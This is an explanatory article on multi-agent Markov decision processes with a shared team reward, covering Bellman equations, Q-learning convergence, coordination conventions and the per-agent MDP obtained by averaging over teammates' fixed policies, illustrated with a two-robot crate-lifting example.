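# Multi-agent Markov decision processes with a shared reward, and the per-agent problem obtained by averaging over the other agents

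## Markov decision processes, policies and best responses

A multi-agent Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a team of agents that act simultaneously at each step and receive one shared reward. For example, suppose two warehouse robots must together lift a crate that has a pair of low handles and a pair of high ones. At each step, each robot grips a low or high handle and pulls. The crate usually goes up if both robots grip at the same height; otherwise, it usually tips and drops back to the floor. The team earns its reward only when the crate is up.

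An engineer who programs robot 1 can model the two robots together, with one decision that covers both. A shortcut is to treat robot 2 as one more thing that affects the crate, like the weight of the load or the friction of the floor. Each robot can then treat the other as part of its surroundings and solve an ordinary one-agent problem. This roughly works as long as the other robot's behaviour stays the same, but the problem changes whenever that behaviour does. To make this precise, we first need the one-agent model.

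### The model of one agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts: a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The environment then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)$. If the reward is random, $r(s,a)$ is its expected value. Throughout, $S$ and $A$ are finite.

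For robot 1, the crate problem has two states, *floor* and *up*. Once the crate is up, it stays up and yields no further reward. Suppose robot 2's behavior is fixed, so that the crate rises with probability 0.74 when robot 1 grips low and 0.26 when it grips high (both numbers are derived below using the law of total probability). A successful lift gives a reward of 10, so the expected reward on the floor is 7.4 for the low grip and 2.6 for the high one.

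A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent would gain nothing by also using the history of earlier states and actions. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a survey of the theory, that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and that in a finite MDP this policy can also be deterministic.

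The agent aims for a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The discount factor keeps this sum finite, since no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$ if no reward exceeds 1. It also determines how much less a reward is worth when it is delayed. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a corridor of three cells and a goal at one end that gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only the cell next to the goal has any value, because the agent considers only the next reward. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer the direct route, since walking away and coming back gives the same return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest path gives the highest return.

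### Values and the Bellman equations

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ once, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Two equations, the Bellman equations for a fixed policy, tie them together:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

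$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The equations are linear, and they have exactly one solution when $\gamma < 1$.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and robot 1 always grips high. The crate stays on the floor with probability 0.74, so $V = 2.6 + 0.9 \times 0.74 \times V$, which gives $V \approx 7.78$. Gripping low once and high from then on has value $7.4 + 0.9 \times 0.26 \times 7.78 \approx 9.22$, so "always high" cannot be optimal. Action values are mainly used for comparisons like this, which show whether a single deviation increases the value. If no single deviation from a policy increases the value in any state, the policy is optimal.

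For the optimal policy the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation. It too has a unique solution, and an agent that takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state behaves optimally. For robot 1, $Q^*$ is about 9.66 for the low grip and 9.03 for the high grip. These values differ much less than the immediate rewards (7.4 and 2.6) because a failed pull causes only a delay.

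If the agent knows $P$ and $r$, it can find $Q^*$ by value iteration. It starts with a guess, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result as the new guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting guess within the range of possible values, Belomestny and colleagues bound the error after $k$ passes by $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is below 0.0003 after a hundred passes.

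### Q-learning

An agent that does not know $P$ and $r$ can learn $Q^*$ from experience. In Q-learning it keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it changes that one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. In Murphy's corridor, with $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and every entry starting at 0, the entry for stepping from the last cell to the goal becomes 1 in the first episode. The entry for stepping forward from the cell before it becomes 0.9 in the second episode, and the one for the farthest cell becomes 0.81 in the third, so the reward's effect on the table spreads back one cell per episode.

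Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, explain Q-learning as a noisy form of value iteration. It needs no model because the environment picks $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, so the target equals, on average, the right-hand side of the optimality equation for the current table. For Q-learning to converge, the noise in the targets has to average out over the updates.

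Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under conditions that matter a good deal once there is a second robot.

- **Fixed dynamics.** The probabilities of the next state and the mean reward depend only on the current state and action, and they are the same at every step. Rewards are bounded.
- **Endless trials.** The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this may look strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less.
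- **Shrinking steps.** For each pair of state and action, the step sizes over successive visits add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

A step size of $1/k$ on the $k$-th visit meets the last condition. The step sizes sum to infinity, so the entry can move arbitrarily far from a bad initial guess, but they shrink fast enough that the effect of the noise goes to zero.

The proof relies on the dynamics being fixed. Watkins and Dayan imagine that the agent writes each experience (state, action, reward, next state) on a card and stacks the cards in order, and they define an artificial game on this deck. To take action $a$ in state $s$, a player goes down from the top to the first card that matches both and tosses a biased coin, whose probability of heads is the step size the agent used for that experience. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves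 to its next state and continues with the cards below it. On tails, the player looks for the next match further down. If the player reaches the bottom, they receive the initial table entry and the game ends.

The Q-learning table after $n$ experiences holds exactly the optimal action values of this game, played from the top of an $n$-card deck. As the deck grows, the game's transition probabilities and rewards approach those of the real environment, and so do its optimal values. This argument requires a single real environment. If the cards near the bottom record a robot 2 that gripped low and the cards near the top record a robot 2 that grips high, the deck mixes two environments and the argument no longer applies.

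Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, used the proof assistant Lean 4 to verify that Q-learning converges when it learns from a single continuous run of experience. The agent follows a fixed policy while it learns. Under this policy, it can get from any state-action pair to any other (irreducibility), and the numbers of steps in which it can return to a pair are not all multiples of some number greater than 1 (aperiodicity). The step size at time $t$ is $1/(t+2)^\nu$ with $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1, and Zhang attributes the lower limit to the proof technique.

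Zhang also expects that the formal framework would need major changes to handle a learner that changes its own behaviour as it learns. This difficulty comes from the proof method, not from a change in the environment. Watkins and Dayan let the learner choose its actions however it likes, as long as it keeps trying all of them. If robot 1 changes its behaviour, different table entries get new data, but the data still describe the same environment until robot 2 changes its behaviour.

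### Stationary and Markov

"Fixed dynamics" combines two properties that people often run together. A process is *stationary* if its transition probabilities and expected rewards do not change over time. It is *Markov* if the current state and action suffice to predict the next state and reward, so that earlier history adds nothing. (Authors also use "stationary" of policies. Belomestny and colleagues apply it to any policy that depends only on the current state.)

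A process can be Markov even if its transition probabilities change over time. Suppose frost builds up on the handles, and a low grip succeeds with probability 0.74 during the first hour and 0.40 during the second. The transition probabilities then depend on time, written $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$, so the process is non-stationary. It is still Markov because, once the hour, state and action are known, a record of earlier pulls doesn't help predict the next state.

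A process can also follow the same rule all day without being Markov. Suppose robot 1's motor overheats, so that a pull straight after another pull tends to fail. The state *floor* leaves out the motor's temperature, so predicting whether the next pull will succeed requires knowing about the last one.

Putting the missing information into the state formally fixes both defects. Murphy notes that one can always restore the Markov property by expanding the state to include the past, and adding the clock to the state makes the frosty crate stationary again. For a learner, this fix can be worse than the original defect. If the state includes a clock that never resets, no state recurs, so the agent cannot try every action in every state infinitely often.

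Robot 2 can cause either problem. If it switches grip at a set hour, robot 1 faces a process that changes over time. If it adjusts its grip in response to earlier pulls, those pulls help predict the next one, and the Markov property may fail. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions under which the property fails for agents that learn at the same time without communicating.

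### The law of total probability

The figures 0.74 and 0.26 come from a rule of elementary probability. If exactly one of the events $B_1, B_2, \dots$ must occur, the probability of any event $A$ is

$$P(A) = \sum_k P(B_k)\, P(A \mid B_k).$$

Suppose that robot 2 grips low with probability 0.8, that the crate rises with probability 0.9 when the grips match, and that it rises with probability 0.1 when they differ. If robot 1 grips low, then:

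- robot 2 grips low and the crate rises: $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$
- robot 2 grips high and the crate rises: $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$

The total is 0.74. If robot 1 grips high, the corresponding sum is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$. Both sums use the weights 0.8 and 0.2 because robot 2 chooses without seeing what robot 1 does. If robot 2 watched robot 1 and copied it, each of robot 1's grips would need a different pair of weights.

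The Bellman equations for a fixed policy use this law, since they weight each action value by the probability that the agent takes that action. Averaging the transition probabilities over all of an agent's actions in the same way leaves a process with no decisions, with transition probabilities $P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s,a)$. Averaging over the other agents applies the same operation only to their actions, so the remaining agent still chooses its own.

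### Best responses and Nash equilibria

We number the agents from 1 to $n$ and write $i$ for the agent under discussion and $-i$ for all the others. Agent $i$'s action is $a_i$, the list of the other agents' actions is $a_{-i}$, and the joint action is $a = (a_i, a_{-i})$. Likewise, $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ is the list of the others' policies. The state $s$ and the reward $r$ have no index because all the agents share them.

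A *best response* to the other agents' policies $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy $\pi_i$ that maximises agent $i$'s expected return while those policies stay fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

If robot 2 grips low with probability 0.8, robot 1's best response is to grip low, which raises the crate with probability 0.74, compared with 0.26 for gripping high. If robot 2 grips low with probability 0.2, these two values are swapped and the best response is to grip high. At exactly 0.5, the crate rises half the time whatever robot 1 does, so every policy is a best response.

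The crate problem therefore has more than one Nash equilibrium. Both robots gripping low is one and both gripping high is another, each with a value of about 9.89. If each robot tosses a fair coin at every step, that is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its own policy alone, but its value is only about 9.09.

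## The multi-agent model with one shared reward

In the crate problem, each robot must know what the other does before it can work out a best response. An engineer who controls both robots can avoid this circular dependence by choosing their actions together. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) described the multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP) as a model for such teams, to find out how far single-agent planning and learning methods extend to several agents.

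### Boutilier's definition

An MMDP consists of:

- a finite set $S$ of states
- a finite set of agents, numbered from 1 to $n$
- a finite set $A_i$ of individual actions for each agent $i$
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$
- a reward function $R(s)$, which gives one real number per state for the whole team.

All agents observe the state and act at the same moment. Their choices form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$. The crate problem has two agents with two actions each, so there are four joint actions. Because the crate's chance of rising depends on whether the two grips match, the transition probabilities for robot 1's low grip are undefined until we specify how robot 2 behaves.

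Current papers usually let the reward depend on the joint action as well as the state. Matsunaga, Na and colleagues (2026) do this in *ACPO*, a paper on training cooperative agents, and we do the same with $r(s,a)$. The two forms can describe the same problem. To get back to $R(s)$, a modeller can add a state *just lifted* between *floor* and *up* and attach the reward of 10 to it. Every reward then arrives one step later, so every return is multiplied by $\gamma$ and the ranking of policies stays the same.

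Boutilier views this model both as an MDP whose action is distributed over several agents and as a stochastic game in which all players have the same payoff. A stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, has the same states, joint actions and transition probabilities, but each agent $i$ has its own reward function $r_i(s,a)$. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, lists three special cases of a stochastic game: with one agent it is an MDP, with a single state it is a repeated game, and with equal rewards for all agents it is an MMDP.

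All agents in an MMDP receive the same reward, so any change that helps one helps them all. This removes much of what makes games hard. Suppose instead that robot 2 were a saboteur that earned 10 whenever a pull failed. If robot 1 always gripped low, robot 2 would grip high. Robot 1 would then do better to grip high, robot 2 would respond by gripping low, and so on. No pair of fixed grips is an equilibrium, so both robots have to randomise.

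### What a shared reward requires

The agents share a reward if they all rank joint policies in the same way. The simplest way to ensure this is to give every agent the same reward at every step and the same discount factor. Agents with equal rewards can disagree if their discount factors differ. For example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ prefers a reward of 1.5 one step later to a reward of 1 now, while an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ prefers the reward of 1 now. The rewards can differ in scale, however. If robot 2's reward is always three times robot 1's, the two still agree on which joint policy is best.

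A shared reward does not require equal contributions. Both robots receive 10 for a lifted crate even if one did most of the work, and neither can tell from the reward alone what its own grip contributed.

Designers often start from individual rewards and add them up. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, treat a team as one MDP whose reward is the total over all agents, $r(s,a) = \sum_i r_i(s,a)$. This is an MMDP provided each agent maximises the total rather than its own term. Suppose that clearing an aisle costs a robot 3 units of energy and saves each of the two robots 2 units. The team gains $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$, so a robot that maximises the total clears the aisle. A robot that maximises only its own term does not, because it would get $2 - 3 = -1$.

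Engineers sometimes choose the shared form to avoid such conflicts. In *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026), some agents set motorway speed limits and others control the traffic lights on the on-ramps. All agents receive the same reward, which combines safety, travel efficiency, ramp queues and smoothness of control, so a ramp agent gains nothing by shortening its own queue if doing so harms motorway traffic more than it helps the ramp.

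### Solving the team's problem as one MDP

A central planner that knows $P$ and $r$ can treat each joint action as a single action and use ordinary value iteration to compute a value $Q^*(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and joint action $a$. In the crate problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, a matching pair of grips has value 9.89 and a mismatched pair about 9.01. In each state, the planner picks a joint action with the highest $Q^*$ and sends each robot its component.

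An MMDP always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, so the planner never needs to randomise. If a joint policy $\pi$ picks the joint action in state $s$ and the team acts optimally afterwards, the expected return is $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^*(s,a)$. This is a weighted average of the joint action values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The planner can therefore put all the probability on one best joint action without lowering the expected return. It can do this in every state, because the choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another.

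This matters for agents that act without a central controller. Such agents usually draw their actions independently, which makes their joint policy a product policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

A deterministic joint policy is always a product policy, since each $\pi_i$ gives probability 1 to one action. The best product policy is therefore as good as the best joint policy of any kind.

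Product policies nevertheless exclude many joint behaviours. Suppose the planner tosses one coin and tells both robots to grip low on heads and high on tails. No product policy reproduces this. If the robots grip low independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, avoiding (low, high) requires $p(1-q) = 0$, so $p = 0$ or $q = 1$. But if $p = 0$ they never both grip low, and if $q = 1$ they never both grip high.

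The planner's coin policy is optimal, with value 9.89, because the grips always match. But if each robot follows its own half of the policy ("grip low with probability 0.5") by tossing a separate coin, the result is the coin-tossing equilibrium described earlier, whose value is only 9.09. More generally, Garrido-Merchán notes that an arbitrarily chosen optimal joint policy need not factorise. To split a policy among the agents, the planner has to pick an optimal one that factorises, as any deterministic one does.

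### The number of joint actions

Garrido-Merchán lists the planning problem as solvable in time polynomial in the number of states times the number of joint actions, but the number of joint actions is exponential in the number of agents. With 7 agents and 6 actions each, there are $6^7 = 279{,}936$ joint actions in every state. An eighth agent raises the number to 1,679,616.

The number of joint actions slows learning as much as it slows planning. A Q-learner over joint actions has to try every joint action in every state infinitely often to meet Watkins and Dayan's condition for convergence. At one joint action per second, trying all 279,936 once in a single state takes more than three days.

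If each of the seven agents kept values only for its own actions, the team would store $7 \times 6 = 42$ numbers per state. Similarly, a general joint policy needs 279,935 free probabilities per state, while a product policy needs 35. But the 42 individual values cannot in general replace the joint table, which gives the value of each of agent 1's actions against every combination of the others' actions. An individual table holds only one number per action.

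Some teams have enough structure to avoid the full table. Guestrin and colleagues consider action values that are sums of local terms, each of which involves only a few agents, as in this example with four agents:

$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)$$

When each agent has six actions, searching all joint actions takes $6^4 = 1{,}296$ evaluations. Guestrin and colleagues instead maximise over one agent at a time. Agent 4's action appears only in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$, so for each of the 36 combinations of $a_2$ and $a_3$, the algorithm finds agent 4's best action and stores it with its value. This takes $36 \times 6 = 216$ evaluations and leaves three agents. Eliminating agent 3 takes another 216, agent 2 takes 36 and agent 1 takes 6, for a total of 474. The agents then recover the best joint action in reverse order. Agent 1 announces its choice, agent 2 picks the action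 stored for that choice, and agents 3 and 4 pick theirs in the same way.

The saving in computation depends on which agents affect which others. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of agents that the algorithm has to consider together during an elimination, so there is no saving if one term involves all seven agents. The long-run value of a state rarely splits exactly into local terms. Guestrin and colleagues approximate it by a weighted sum of local functions, but note that this approximation generally has no guarantee of quality.

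### The coordination problem

Agents that each solve the joint MDP exactly may still fail to coordinate if it has more than one optimal joint action. In an example of Boutilier's, two agents each choose left or right and receive a shared reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The joint actions (left, left) and (right, right) are both optimal. A central planner can pick either one and tell both agents what to do. If the agents compute the solution separately, agent 1 may choose left, as in (left, left), while agent 2 chooses right, as in (right, right), and they receive a reward of 0.

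The agents fail because they have no way to agree on one of several equally good answers, even though both know the model completely. Garrido-Merchán describes the same failure between trained agents. Two separate training runs of a matching game can each reach the maximum return of 1, one by settling on the first symbol and the other on the second. An agent from the first run then gets 0 when paired with an agent from the second. The training returns don't reveal this problem, so he recommends also measuring "cross-play", the return when agents from different runs are paired.

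In a problem with many states, Boutilier breaks coordination down into *state games*. The state game for $s$ is a one-step game in which every agent receives $Q^*(s,a)$ for the joint action $a$. When the crate is on the floor, each agent receives 9.89 for matching grips and 9.01 for a mismatch, so the state game is the left/right game with different numbers. If the agents pick a best joint action in every state game, they follow an optimal joint policy. They can settle each state separately because all the best joint actions in a state have the same value, so choosing among them doesn't change the other state games.

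To reach agreement without communication, Boutilier proposes a lexicographic convention, which picks the best joint action that comes first in dictionary order. It rests on three assumptions:

- the agents have an order
- the actions of each agent have an order
- all agents know these orders.

Suppose three agents have the optimal joint actions (right, left, left), (left, right, right) and (left, right, left), and left comes before right. The convention first keeps the joint actions in which agent 1's action comes earliest in the order, which rules out (right, left, left). Agent 2 goes right in both of the remaining joint actions, so the convention moves on to agent 3 and selects (left, right, left), where agent 3 goes left. Each agent can do this calculation alone and then take its own action from the result. In the two-agent game, the convention selects (left, left).

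The convention only breaks ties, so the agents must also agree on which joint actions are tied. A planner with exact values ensures this, but agents that learn their own estimates may disagree. Suppose agent 1 estimates (left, left) at 1.001 and (right, right) at 0.999, and agent 2 has the two values swapped. Neither sees a tie, so agent 1 plays left and agent 2 plays right without using the convention. Boutilier also considers agents that learn a convention through repeated play. This removes the need to assume an agreed order, but the agents miscoordinate for a while.

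A subtler weakness of state games is that their payoffs assume the agents will coordinate in every later state. Suppose a team can take a sure reward of 0.7 now, or spend this step moving to a left/right game that it plays once. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the move has a computed value of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the planner selects it. If the agents have no convention and guess independently, they match half the time, so the move is worth only 0.45 and they should take the sure reward.

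Boutilier later addressed this in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the MDP. For example, suppose the left/right game repeats forever, and the agents guess until they match, then keep repeating that choice. One extra bit records whether they have matched. Once they have, the game is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Before that, its value satisfies $V = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives about 9.09. Without the extra bit, the planner would use 10 in both cases and overrate situations in which the agents have yet to agree.

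### A game with two states

The crate problem has only one state in which the robots' choices matter, so we use a slightly larger game to show how the agents' choices in one state affect the rewards available in another. The game is the case study in *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*. Two agents each have the actions 0 and 1. In state 0, the joint action (1,1) leads to state 1, any other joint action leaves the game in state 0, and no joint action gives a reward. In state 1, every joint action leads back to state 0, but only (1,1) gives a reward, which is 1. So the agents have to cooperate once to reach state 1 and again to collect the reward.

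Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and suppose both agents always take action 1. The game then alternates between the two states, and their values satisfy

$$V(0) = 0 + 0.9\,V(1), \qquad V(1) = 1 + 0.9\,V(0).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V(0) = 0.9 + 0.81\,V(0)$, so $V(0) = 0.9/0.19 \approx 4.74$ and $V(1) = 1/0.19 \approx 5.26$. Starting from state 0, the team receives 1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and adding up these discounted rewards gives the same value, $0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots \approx 4.74$.

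To check that these values are optimal, suppose the team deviates once and then returns to (1,1). Any other joint action leads from every state to state 0 without a reward, so the deviation has value $0.9 \times 4.74 \approx 4.26$.

| State | Joint action | Reward | Next state | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0 | any other | 0 | 0 | 4.26 |
| 1 | (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 5.26 |
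| 1 | any other | 0 | 0 | 4.26 |

Always taking (1,1) is optimal because no single deviation raises the value in either state. The joint action (1,1) is also the only best one in each state game, so two agents that know the model need no convention here. However, the game also has a Nash equilibrium in which both agents always take action 0 and receive zero reward.

### What recent papers model this way

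Matsunaga and colleagues write that an MMDP underlies every cooperative problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They test their own method on simulated warehouse robots, on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and on simulated bodies whose joints are divided among several agents. For them the MMDP defines the goal, the highest shared return, but the agents must reach it with a policy that factorises and without exchanging messages as they act. (If each agent also sees only part of the state, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP.)

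The agents can be software rather than physical machines. In *Sequential Multi-Agent Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Lu, Xue and colleagues (2025) assign one agent to each setting of an optimisation algorithm, and all agents share a reward for how well the algorithm runs. One of their examples has four kinds of settings, including the type of operator that generates new candidate solutions and that operator's parameters. They use several agents partly because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of settings. They also let the agents choose in sequence within each step, so that each agent sees the choices made before its own. In the left/right game this would remove the coordination problem, since agent 2 could copy agent 1, but it requires communication at every step.

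*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) applies the model to two agents built on large language models. The paper uses the reward to define rational behaviour, not to train the agents. Each agent should pick its part of a joint action that maximises the shared value. The paper adds that both must agree on the same optimal joint action, which is Boutilier's coordination problem.

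Other papers change parts of the definition. In *GeoPAR* (2026), each agent selects a task, waits or returns to a depot, and two agents may select the same task. Before the environment responds, a conflict-handling function removes the duplicate or makes one of the agents wait. If we treat this function as part of the transition probabilities, the model is still an MMDP, except that the available actions depend on the state.

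*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) departs further from Boutilier's model. Each agent has a local state that only its own actions affect, so the agents interact only through the reward. The reward depends on everything the team visits over a whole run. It has diminishing returns, so a visit adds less if the team has already covered similar ground. The current state does not show what the team has covered, so the policies may also use memory of earlier steps.

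*MAT-Agent* (2025) uses several agents with one joint reward to adjust the training of a machine-learning model. To analyse how one agent learns, the paper fixes the other agents' policies and averages over their actions, which turns that agent's task into an ordinary MDP.

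## Averaging over the other agents

The averaging step in *MAT-Agent* works for any MMDP. We pick one agent, $i$, and assume that every other agent $j$ follows a fixed policy $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ that depends only on the current state. We want the probability that the state becomes $s'$ when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, but the MMDP specifies transition probabilities only for joint actions.

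### Deriving the per-agent MDP

The other agents take exactly one list of actions $a_{-i}$ at each step, so the law of total probability lets us sum over the possible lists:

$$\Pr(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Pr(a_{-i} \mid s,a_i)\; \Pr(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

The last factor is the joint model's $P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$. The factor before it could in principle depend on $a_i$. It does not here, because the agents act at the same moment and randomise independently given the state:

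$$\Pr(a_{-i} \mid s,a_i) = \Pr(a_{-i} \mid s) = \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

We write $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for this product. Substituting it into the sum gives the averaged transition probabilities, and the same weights give the averaged reward:

$$\bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

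The per-agent MDP consists of the original states $S$, agent $i$'s own actions $A_i$, the averaged transitions $\bar P_i$, the averaged reward $\bar r_i$ and the original discount factor $\gamma$. Both averages depend on $\pi_{-i}$, so the MDP changes when the teammates' policies change.

Matsunaga and colleagues call this construction the reduced MDP, Garrido-Merchán's monograph calls it the induced MDP, and *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls it the "averaged" MDP. In *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Context Modeling Problem* (2025), Li, Bao and Gao use the same formulas to describe the task of an agent that sees only the state, its own action and the shared reward.

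The figures 0.74 and 0.26 in the crate problem came from the first formula. For an example with more than one decision, take the two-state game, in which (1,1) leads from state 0 to state 1 and then earns a reward of 1. Suppose agent 2 plays action 1 with probability 0.5 in both states. Agent 1 then faces this MDP:

| State | Agent 1's action | Averaged reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 |
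| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original game is deterministic once both actions are known, but agent 1 faces random transitions and rewards because its partner's coin toss is now part of the environment. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its mean reward is 0.5.

### Checking that the result is an MDP

The averaged transition probabilities cannot be negative, since every term in the sum is a product of probabilities. They also add up to 1 over the next states:

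$$\sum_{s'} \bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) = 1$$

The averaged reward lies between the smallest and the largest joint reward, so it stays bounded.

Agent $i$'s process is Markov. The other agents look only at the current state, so they choose $a_{-i}$ with probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ whatever happened earlier, and the joint transition probabilities don't depend on the past either. The derivation therefore gives the same $\bar P_i$ and $\bar r_i$ for every history. The process is also stationary, since the derivation gives the same result at every step because neither $\pi_{-i}$ nor $P$ changes over time.

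Averaging can weaken an agent's influence on the next state but cannot strengthen it. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, measures this influence by the largest total variation distance between next-state distributions that one agent can cause by switching its action while the others keep theirs. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the two-state game the maximum is 1, because agent 1 alone decides whether the game moves from state 0 to state 1 when the partner plays 1. Switching agent 1's action in state 0 changes the probability of reaching state 1 by only 0.5 against the half-random partner, and has no effect against a partner who always plays 0.

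### The value of a policy is the same in both models

Let $\bar V_i(s)$ be the value of agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ in the per-agent MDP, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the value of the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ in the MMDP. Then $\bar V_i(s) = V^\pi(s)$ for every state $s$ and every policy $\pi_i$.

To prove this, start from the Bellman equation for the joint policy, with the sum over joint actions split into agent $i$'s part and the others' part:

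$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) \Big[\, r(s,a_i,a_{-i}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

The number $V^\pi(s')$ is the same whichever joint action led to $s'$. The inner sum over $a_{-i}$ therefore acts only on $r$ and $P$, and turns them into their averages:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \Big[\, \bar r_i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\, V^\pi(s') \Big]$$

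This is the Bellman equation for $\pi_i$ in the per-agent MDP. It has exactly one solution, and by definition that solution is $\bar V_i$. Hence $V^\pi = \bar V_i$.

In the two-state game, suppose agent 1 always plays 1 against the half-random partner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its values satisfy

$$V(0) = 0.9\,\big(0.5\,V(1) + 0.5\,V(0)\big), \qquad V(1) = 0.5 + 0.9\,V(0).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $V(0) = 0.225 + 0.855\,V(0)$, so $V(0) = 0.225/0.145 \approx 1.55$ and $V(1) \approx 1.90$. By the equality, the team earns these values when one agent always plays 1 and the other tosses a coin. Two agents that always play 1 earn 4.74 from state 0, about three times as much.

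If agent 1 plays 0 once, in either state, it gets no reward and moves to state 0, which gives a value of $0.9 \times 1.55 \approx 1.40$. This is less than both 1.55 and 1.90, so no single deviation helps and "always 1" is optimal in the per-agent MDP. Since the two models agree on the value of every policy of agent 1, "always 1" is also a best response to this partner in the original game. Garrido-Merchán states more generally that, in stochastic games with the others' policies fixed, the optimal policies of the per-agent MDP are exactly the best responses.

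The Bellman proof covers policies that depend only on the current state. For a policy that also uses earlier states and agent $i$'s earlier actions, we can compare the probabilities of sequences of states and agent $i$'s actions. In both models, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probability of the first state, agent $i$'s probability of choosing each action given what came before, and $\bar P_i$ for each transition. Each sequence therefore has the same probability in both models, so the expected rewards agree at every step.

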